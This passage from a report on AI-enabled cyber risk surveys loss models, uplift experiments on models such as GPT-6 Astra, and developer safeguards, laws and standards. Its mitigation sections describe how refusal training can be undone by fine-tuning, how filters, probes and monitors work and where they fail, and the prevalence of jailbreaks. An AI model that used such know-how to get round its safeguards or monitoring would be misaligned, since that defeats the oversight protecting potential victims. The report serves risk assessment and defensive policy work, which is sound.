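Cheaper attacks may also mean more attacks, or more successful ones. Quantitative models combine these effects in one formula:

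expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar product and subtracts the result for the same attacks without AI to find the harm that AI adds. As a constructed example, suppose that without AI, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $2.5 million a year. If AI attracts 20 more attackers and raises attempts to 15 each and the success rate to 6 percent, the expected loss becomes $5.4 million. AI has added $2.9 million, more than doubling the loss, although no single factor rose by more than half.

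*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. It calculates the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the necessary steps, each on the assumption that the attacker has completed the previous one. Five steps with a 55 percent chance each give an overall chance of about 5 percent, and raising one step to 66 percent increases that to about 6 percent.

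The inputs are historical data on attacks without AI and expert estimates of how each factor changes once a model can solve a given benchmark task. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part estimated one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For wider coverage, the team had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. A simulation then sampled repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a range of expected yearly losses.

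In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. The sizes of the increases are much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

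They publish the numbers partly so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult with a label such as "remote". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that the numbers can help find the bottleneck steps where a mitigation would do the most good. Cybercrime suits this approach comparatively well because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, it has a standard list of attack steps and decades of threat intelligence, whereas loss of control over AI has neither.

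Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, either by getting around safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model, so their estimates don't depend on how good a provider's safeguards are. The formula doesn't require this assumption. In the constructed example, if safeguards deny the model to half of the people who would otherwise misuse it, and those people behave as they would have without AI, the added loss falls from $2.9 million to $1.45 million. But if those people all switch to an equally capable open-weight model, the total loss doesn't fall.

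### Profiles of attackers

All these estimates depend on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers should specify this before they test a model. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if the assumptions about the attacker are wrong.

Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. The developer chooses one of several tiers for each attribute and records the profile before the evaluation begins. This makes it harder to change the imagined attacker afterwards to suit the result.

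The profile then determines the test design. Someone with little money and one free weekend might make five attempts at a task, so the test should allow the model about five. A group with its own hardware and several months could make hundreds of attempts or retrain the model to remove its refusals, so a test that allowed only five attempts would underestimate the danger.

Companies are often vague about the attackers they have in mind. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic, which develops coding models, gave one of the most specific descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" actors, which Zhang considers too vague to design a test around. Five of the twelve, including Anthropic and Nvidia, didn't describe a cyber attacker at all. Major open-weight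 developers such as DeepSeek have mostly not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

An attacker profile doesn't cover how many such attackers exist or what they want, so it is more useful as an input to the other methods than as an analysis on its own. A quantitative model, for example, needs a separate estimate for each type of attacker.

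### Capability thresholds

Large developers mostly base their release decisions on capability thresholds. Each threshold specifies a dangerous capability, and if a model has it, the developer must have certain safeguards. Developers use test results and expert judgment to assign the model a level, which determines their obligations.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025 and still in force at the time of Zhang's survey, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It must also have security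 controls against theft of the model. At the next level, "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development.

Words such as "reasonably" and "sufficiently" leave a lot to OpenAI's judgment. Its earlier beta framework suggested a more measurable test, whether the model more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the reason for dropping that test is unknown. Magic's threshold is a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. Meta has referred to vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. Both are easier to check than OpenAI's wording, although measuring the cost of an attack has all the problems of the attack-chain method.

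Thresholds have practical advantages. A company can apply them before it knows what products its customers will build, and can commit to safeguards before it has a finished model it is eager to sell. Murray and colleagues object that the company never measures the actual risk, so it can't tell how much the safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough.

The result of a capability test depends partly on the software around the model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve company policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They note that better scaffolding (the tools and instructions that turn a model into an agent) can make new mitigations necessary even if the model's capabilities stay constant. A company that tested its model as a chatbot would have to test it again as an agent.

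### The same model in a new deployment

When the company in the opening example starts selling its staff agent to the public, the six methods respond as follows.

| Method | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The users and reachable machines are different, so the assessor has to make a new table of hazards |
| STPA | The company no longer supervises its users as an employer, so account suspension becomes much more important |
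| Attack chain | The model's score stays the same, but the cost of getting past safeguards may change |
| Quantitative model | More attackers have access, unless the analyst assumed unrestricted access from the start |
| Attacker profile | Anonymous criminals join dishonest employees and thieves of staff accounts |
| Capability threshold | The model's level stays the same, but the safeguards needed to meet its obligations may change |

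The company therefore can't decide from a threshold whether to go ahead with the sale. If the model was at the High level when only staff could use it, it is still at that level after the sale. The company has to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient for the new users, which requires one of the other methods.

For a hosted agent, STPA is probably the best place to start, because it examines controls the provider has and doesn't require a guess at the number of criminals. It can't show whether the next $200,000 should go on identity checks or on faster suspensions. A quantitative model could help with that choice, but only if its estimates are good enough to distinguish between the two options.

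With open weights, the developer has no accounts to suspend and receives little feedback from users. STPA would find few controls after release, and an assessor couldn't hold users to any operating conditions. Assuming unrestricted access is roughly correct here, though it is a weakness when analysing a hosted service. Capability thresholds and attacker profiles are much more useful for open weights, because the developer makes one release decision, which depends mainly on what the model can do and who might use it.

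## Experiments on how much a model helps an attacker

Khlaaf and colleagues tested Codex on general programming rather than on tasks useful to criminals. OpenAI had tested some of those tasks separately when it released the model in 2021. A hazard analysis gets much of its evidence about probability from tests on such tasks, and the results have changed a great deal since then.

### Codex in 2021

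OpenAI's researchers found that Codex was best at boilerplate, meaning code that an experienced engineer could write with little thought. They tried it on several jobs that an attacker might want done:

- Codex struggled to write injection payloads, which are inputs that trick a database or command line into running an attacker's instructions. It had no trouble with a program that encrypts every file in a directory. In general it could supply parts of a malicious program but was not good at writing a whole one.
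- It was worse at finding security flaws than even rudimentary static analysis tools, which scan source code for known kinds of mistake. The researchers found no case in which Codex gave better or quicker results.
- For the text of phishing messages, a model trained on source code had no advantage over an ordinary language model.
- Attackers sometimes publish a malicious software package under a misspelling of a popular package's name. Codex rarely suggested a bad package unprompted, but it would complete a misspelled name that the user had begun to type.

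OpenAI concluded that Codex models did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", because they were no more effective than conventional tools. It said polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its own code so that antivirus software can't recognise it, might be an exception. OpenAI expected rate limits and abuse monitoring to manage this threat in the near term, but said their efficacy might "scale sublinearly" as models improved, meaning that a model twice as capable might get less than twice the protection.

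These tests were informal. OpenAI described the results in words instead of scores and did not compare people working with and without Codex. But it was right to compare Codex with tools that attackers already had, since a model that only matches a free scanner adds little risk. The researchers also expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding flaws that depend on a program's purpose, such as missing permission checks.

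### Testing the model alone

Most later experiments follow one of two designs. In an automated test, researchers give a model a target and some tools, then check whether it reached the goal. In a human uplift trial, they give people the same task with and without a model and compare the results. Automated tests are much cheaper to repeat, so they give a better record of change over time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on cyber tasks since 2023. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level tasks 9 percent of the time in late 2023 and 50 percent two years later. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years of experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates apprentice level with less than a year of experience, while its *How Far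 Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives roughly one to three years.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI measured for over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 5.9.

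Two models that AISI tested soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. It's hard to tell how much better, because only six tasks in the test would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had already limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), because without a limit the success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

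Some experiments test exploit development specifically. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is an attack that uses the flaw to do something the owner hasn't allowed. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers, and the core of the Linux operating system. For each vulnerability, it gave the model an input that triggered the flaw and two hours to turn it into a working exploit. A second agent checked that the model had used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

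With standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 vulnerabilities (about 17 percent), GPT-5.5 on 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on 15. Switching the protections on cut the success rates substantially but not to zero.

GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per vulnerability attempted, including failures, or about $260 per working exploit. Rodriguez and colleagues valued an expert's time at $500,000 a year, or roughly $2,000 per working day. The comparison favours the model, which started with a known flaw and faced no standard protections, but it suggests that costs in this phase could fall considerably.

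OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 percent on the same benchmark, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, though the test conditions may have differed. The benchmark *ExploitBench* (2026) grades the stages between crashing a program and running the attacker's own code. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on it.

OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test's answers in training, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, according to noze. Contamination could explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. During the test, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Based on this and other evidence, OpenAI placed the model above its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

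Irregular, a company that worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, gave the model 226 challenges on current software and hardware that had no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the success rates by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
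| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are at best a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. The improvement also varied across skills. On a separate set of evasion tasks, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51.

OpenAI and Irregular seem to disagree about whether Astra can successfully attack well-protected targets. OpenAI describes expert-led assessments in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two may have meant different things by "hardened", and the experts in OpenAI's assessments may have directed the model towards more promising approaches.

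### Attacks on a whole network

An exploit is usually only one step in an attack. To test a longer sequence, researchers build a cyber range, which is a simulated network for the model to work through. One of AISI's ranges, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. AISI reports that Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. But the network was weakly defended, with no staff looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

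AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

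The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than following a known procedure. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This is strong evidence that a current hazard analysis should not rate autonomous attacks on a reasonably secure network as "improbable".

How often such an attack would work on a real company is much less certain. Zorz lists several reasons for caution that AISI gives in its technical report:

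- The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and nobody responded to incidents.
- AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services.

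The lack of a security team probably matters most. Defenders would have had many hours to notice an intruder, and Irregular's results suggest that avoiding detection is one of Astra's weaker skills. Automated protection alone is less reassuring, because *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges for testing models, found that models could sometimes alter an attack program to get past a machine's defences.

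However, Zorz notes that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guiding it could all improve on these results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### People with and without a model

AISI had already commissioned the research organisation RAND to study that question for less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the study. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges that formed three complete attack chains, covering network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers gave half of the participants access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and assigned the other half to work without AI.

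Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, so the models may have helped mainly by teaching them the basics or keeping them motivated.

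The models may have had an effect even where the result was not statistically significant. In a hypothetical trial with 40 novices in each group, about half of whom finish the chain, chance alone would produce a gap of 18 percentage points or more about one time in ten. The harder chains were even less informative, since a model could have helped people a good deal without getting them to the end.

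The safeguards were also active in this trial, unlike in most of the automated tests. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, which slowed some of them down.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the same RAND team (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then gave the challenges to a coding agent instead of human participants. The agent was Claude Code, running two Anthropic models available in April 2026. With simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human operator only had to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

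The models in the retest were newer than those in the trial, and they ran as agents, which do the work that a chatbot leaves to its user. The retest can't separate the effects of these two changes, but a provider that had relied on the trial would have underestimated its coding agent. However, the retest is not an uplift trial. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, but they did not test this with novices.

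A more recent trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did give people an agent. Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience, matched them in pairs by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, chosen partly because it rarely interrupted authorised security work. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network and report what they found. Each confirmed finding earned from one point, for information with no demonstrated effect, to eight, for complete control of a machine.

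Participants with the agent scored an average of 65.95 points, against 26.75 for those without it, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen participants with the agent got into the internal network, compared with three without it. Skill still mattered, since the best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone once. It scored 76, more than the average for either group, but never reached the internal network. An automated test of the agent would have rated it as highly as a person using it if the test counted findings, and as a complete failure if it counted only access to the internal network. Either way, the test would not have shown that the agent and a person together often got further than either did separately. A single run is weak evidence, however, and a stronger model might not have needed a person's help.

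Participants with the agent were also much more likely to act against systems they had no permission to test. Fifteen of the 20 did so at least once, compared with two in the other group. This is mainly a problem for professionals, since criminals already act without permission.

Researchers have not settled who benefits most. In the RAND trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. Hack The Box, a security training company, found the opposite when it analysed 1,078 teams in a three-day hacking competition. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the best teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. But only 120 teams used agents, and because they were not randomly assigned to do so, they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores.

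### The right comparison

Both randomised trials compare AI with no AI, which is becoming a less realistic comparison. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience and found that 159 had used language models for that work in the previous year. Criminals can use other models, stolen passwords and purchased malware. Zhang points out that estimates of the risk a new model adds depend on a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

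The best open-weight model is probably the most useful baseline for a provider deciding whether to restrict a hosted model. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a hosted model with that lead can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. This estimate is crude, but the gap is much smaller than the one between having a current model and having none.

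AISI tested the Zero Energy models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and Wang and colleagues did the same in their main experiments, to measure the limit of what the models could do. This is fairly realistic for open-weight models, but for a hosted model the result is an attacker's chance of success after getting past the safeguards.

A hypothetical example shows how much these conditions matter. A model succeeds in 60 percent of test runs, the provider's safeguards stop nine out of ten real attempts, and the victim's security team stops half of the rest, so each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the provider might close the account after the second one, or the attacker might learn from each failure. If the attacker uses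 an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards, the chance per attempt is 30 percent, and at least one success in 20 independent attempts is almost certain.

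## Surveys of the mitigations developers use

Anyone who wants to misuse a hosted model faces safeguards like those AISI disabled for its tests. Several organisations have surveyed these safeguards, mostly using companies' own documents and discussions with company staff.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, August 2026) sorts five current practices into three levels. Training-data filtering and post-training (any training after the main run) change the model itself. Monitoring and access control apply once people are using the model. Evaluation before deployment belongs to governance, because its results help developers set the conditions of release and design the other safeguards.

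Much of the detail on how companies carry out these practices comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It described its members' mitigations in a general report in 2025 and covered cyberattacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

### Changing the model

Developers filter training data by removing documents that could teach a model something dangerous, which they find with keyword lists or with classifiers trained to recognise such material. The best evidence that filtering works comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose training data contained no text on certain dual-use biology topics. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities, and they still did badly on questions related to biological threats after 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the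 missing knowledge.

Withstanding 10,000 steps is a long time compared with the alternatives. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that safeguards added after the main training run last only several hundred steps when outside teams try to remove them. But even 10,000 steps may not be much of an obstacle, since they note that an attack of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They don't know how hard it would be for an attacker to collect the training data, which could be a larger obstacle.

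The evidence is much weaker for hacking. Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole field of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether it can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, and give offensive and defensive security as an example.

Unlearning, which is meant to remove a specific capability after training, has the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum describes such methods as largely experimental and "not widely implemented" against offensive cyber capabilities. Developers therefore rely mostly on safeguards that leave the model's hacking ability in place.

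Refusal training is one mitigation that developers use. In the simplest version, they write examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. For a question about a type of attack, the example might explain how to defend against it but decline to give working steps for carrying it out. Developers can also ask security experts to compare pairs of answers, or have another AI system compare them according to written principles, and then reward the model for giving the preferred kind of answer. Some developers train models to give a safe, limited answer to a dual-use question instead of a flat refusal.

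The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities, and that training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo it. To do this, an attacker needs either the model's weights or a service that lets customers train a hosted model further. Refusal training holds up better against people who can only send prompts, especially if the developer trains the model on known attacks. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one crowdsourcing project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and success rates had been falling but were still relatively high.

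### Controlling use

Monitoring, in the broad sense that includes filters, relies on several kinds of detector:

- A general language model can judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. A developer can set this up quickly, but every check costs time and computing power.
- A language model trained specifically as a classifier takes longer to build and is cheaper to run. It gives a probability, so the developer can choose how strict to be.
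- An activation probe is cheaper still and adds very little delay. The developer generally has to retrain it for each new version of the model.
- Human reviewers may be better at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their code.

When a detector flags possible misuse, the developer can withhold the answer, end the session, pass the case to a reviewer or, in severe cases, report it to the police. Companies usually run several detectors together.

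The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. That rating covers misuse of every kind, and cyber misuse is probably harder to filter than most. The Frontier Model Forum calls detecting malicious intent in this area very difficult. Detecting it often requires knowing who the user is, what the target is, and whether the request would get an attacker past a bottleneck.

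The forum's list of cyber safeguards also includes static analysis tools such as Meta's CodeShield. These tools catch insecure code but do little to stop someone who wants malware, because malware can be well written.

Access control often begins with a staged release. A developer gives a new model to a small group under a strict monitoring agreement, then widens access as it gains confidence in the safeguards. Some developers also run trusted-access programmes, in which vetted defenders get capabilities that the public doesn't.

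The argument for these programmes rests mostly on their design, which should reduce misuse by letting fewer strangers use a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that applicants can fake credentials, people change jobs, and legitimate organisations can employ dishonest staff. Manual vetting is also hard to scale. A small company that can't meet the requirements may lose access to tools that would help it defend itself.

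### Evaluation before release

Developers evaluate a model's capabilities and its safeguards. After a model crosses a capability threshold and receives additional mitigations, forum members typically test whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing safeguards with three kinds of prompt: those the model should refuse, those that call for a cautious or limited answer, and those it should answer in full. A test with only harmful requests would miss over-refusal. The developer can measure each safeguard separately (a classifier's recall, for instance) and then test them together, since some faults appear only in combination. The testers need to know how to attack both AI systems and computer networks, because someone without security expertise may not recognise a dangerous answer.

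Developers of open-weight models also need to find out what their model can do after someone has retrained it. Most don't report having done this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from such tests before release.

### Which mitigations fit which deployment

If we apply these practices to the four deployments of code generation models, the options differ a good deal.

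| Mitigation | Autocomplete | Public API | Coding agent on a hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Possible | Possible | Possible, but the agent may look up what the model doesn't know | Lasts longest, though retraining can restore the knowledge |
| Refusal training | Limited, since there is often only code to continue | Possible | Possible at every step | Stays in the model until someone trains it away |
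| Filters and activation probes | Possible, if fast enough for typing | Possible | Possible, on commands as well as text | Vanish: users can leave them out |
| Monitoring of accounts | Covers the code sent to the vendor | Covers the customer, but may not identify the customer's users | Covers commands and their results | Vanishes |
| Identity checks and rate limits | Possible | Possible for direct customers | Possible | Vanish |
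| Sandboxing and permissions | Little to restrict, since the model only proposes text | Up to the customer | Strong on the provider's machines, weak on the user's own | Up to the user |
| Evaluation before release | Possible, and repeatable after release | Possible, and repeatable after release | Possible, but has to include the agent's tools | Has to include retraining, and can't lead to a recall |

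A developer can release a filter with the model's weights. Companies building legitimate products may well use it, but criminals won't.

Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. They suggest that developers offer limited access to a model before releasing its weights, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards while they still control the model.

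### What companies commit to

Companies also publish their plans, usually in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of these in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the overall score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

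| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including mitigations | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can copy arrangements such as internal audits from other industries. Nobody has an established method for analysing the risks of frontier models, and even the best practices among companies in that area are weak.

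To show that its mitigations are sufficient, a company would have to say how much risk it accepts and how well each mitigation must work to keep the risk below that level. Stelling and colleagues look for pairs of measurable conditions. In a hypothetical pair, if the model can complete half the steps of a test attack, the company's filters must have a recall of at least 95 percent. Without the recall requirement, a company could meet its commitment with a filter that hardly works.

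All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk, and the thresholds in their frameworks often depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached. Companies also tended to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance. Some commitments weakened between versions without a clear explanation. As a result, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the planned mitigations would be enough.

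A low score doesn't necessarily mean a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues compare a young field with industries that have had decades of practice, and they score whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company might also do more or less than it has written down.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines version 1.0 of the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, in which FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, specifies what a safeguard should withstand. The standard concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

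Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of a set of common jailbreaks can reliably get usable help from the model. Timm and colleagues say developers can achieve this with publicly described defences that several companies already use in their products. They recommend five measures:

- monitoring the model's intermediate reasoning, which may reveal a problem before the final answer does
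- monitoring its activations
- separate filters for inputs and outputs, which take the earlier conversation into account
- training the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's
- testing the safeguards against combinations of jailbreaks, not just one at a time

The standard is deliberately easy to meet. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if it works on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one area. One that worked on half of them would not count, though it might still be enough for a criminal willing to keep trying. The standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Failing it is therefore much more informative than passing. It doesn't cover over-refusal, so a developer would need to measure that separately.

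### Legal duties

The European Union and California both have laws that bear on cyber misuse, but neither tells developers which filter or monitor to use.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from attackers. These duties apply to open-weight models too, even though several of the usual mitigations are unavailable for them.

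Stelling and colleagues explain that providers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The code names cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that signatories must address. It defines this risk in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, so a small fraud would not qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing the code is voluntary, but complying with the Act is mandatory, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

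California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework covering catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. A cyberattack must also involve a model acting without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a gang directs a coding agent step by step would probably fall outside the definition, and the size requirement excludes almost all ordinary cybercrime.

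A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The frameworks' vagueness makes this worse, because a company that has promised only to "consider" a mitigation gives a regulator little to enforce.

### What a survey can establish

These surveys indicate that refusal training, filters, monitoring and access control are common among large developers, but that removing hacking knowledge from a model is uncommon. However, two companies can truthfully describe their safeguards in the same way even if the safeguards differ greatly in quality. When Timm and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models in July 2026, they found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A survey of only whether each company had safeguards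 would probably not have revealed this difference.

Surveys also depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's reports draw on its members, who have an interest in showing that they take precautions, although the forum lists the weaknesses of each mitigation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and policymakers have limited information on how well the safeguards work.

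Test results can fill part of this gap, but someone still has to connect them to a decision about release. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call existing evaluations a "patchwork of evidence" and work through a more complete argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer has a team attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort evading them takes. It then puts that estimate into a quantitative model of uplift to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk from misuse to a low level.

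## Tests of refusals and filters

An argument like the one Clymer and colleagues worked through needs measurements of how well each safeguard works. Tests of refusals and filters have to measure how often they block legitimate requests as well as how often they miss misuse.

### Removing material from training data

The *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that filtering training data can work in biology, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test for hacking. Researchers could run one by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes malware, exploits and accounts of attacks, then comparing them on attack tasks and ordinary programming.

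Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that filtering training data would do little, because many attacks rely on working out how a system behaves and writing code to suit it rather than on a remembered exploit. A good programming model needs both of these skills anyway. They add that much of the software attackers might target never appeared in the training data, so there were no exploits for filtering to remove.

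Zhuo and colleagues make this claim while arguing for building offensive AI agents under controlled conditions, but they have no experiment on filtering to support it. They are probably right about skilled attacks. Filtering might still slow down an agent that has to look up each technique, and on a hosted service the provider could inspect those extra steps. However, it would also deprive defenders of material that helps a model recognise an attack.

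### Refusal training

Refusal training uses examples and rewards instead of an explicit rule, so the developer can't know in advance exactly which requests the model will refuse.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, tried to find out what determines whether a model refuses a request. They used 2,390 requests that students had typed while defending live systems in a competition, and trained small classifiers to predict which ones the models had refused. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

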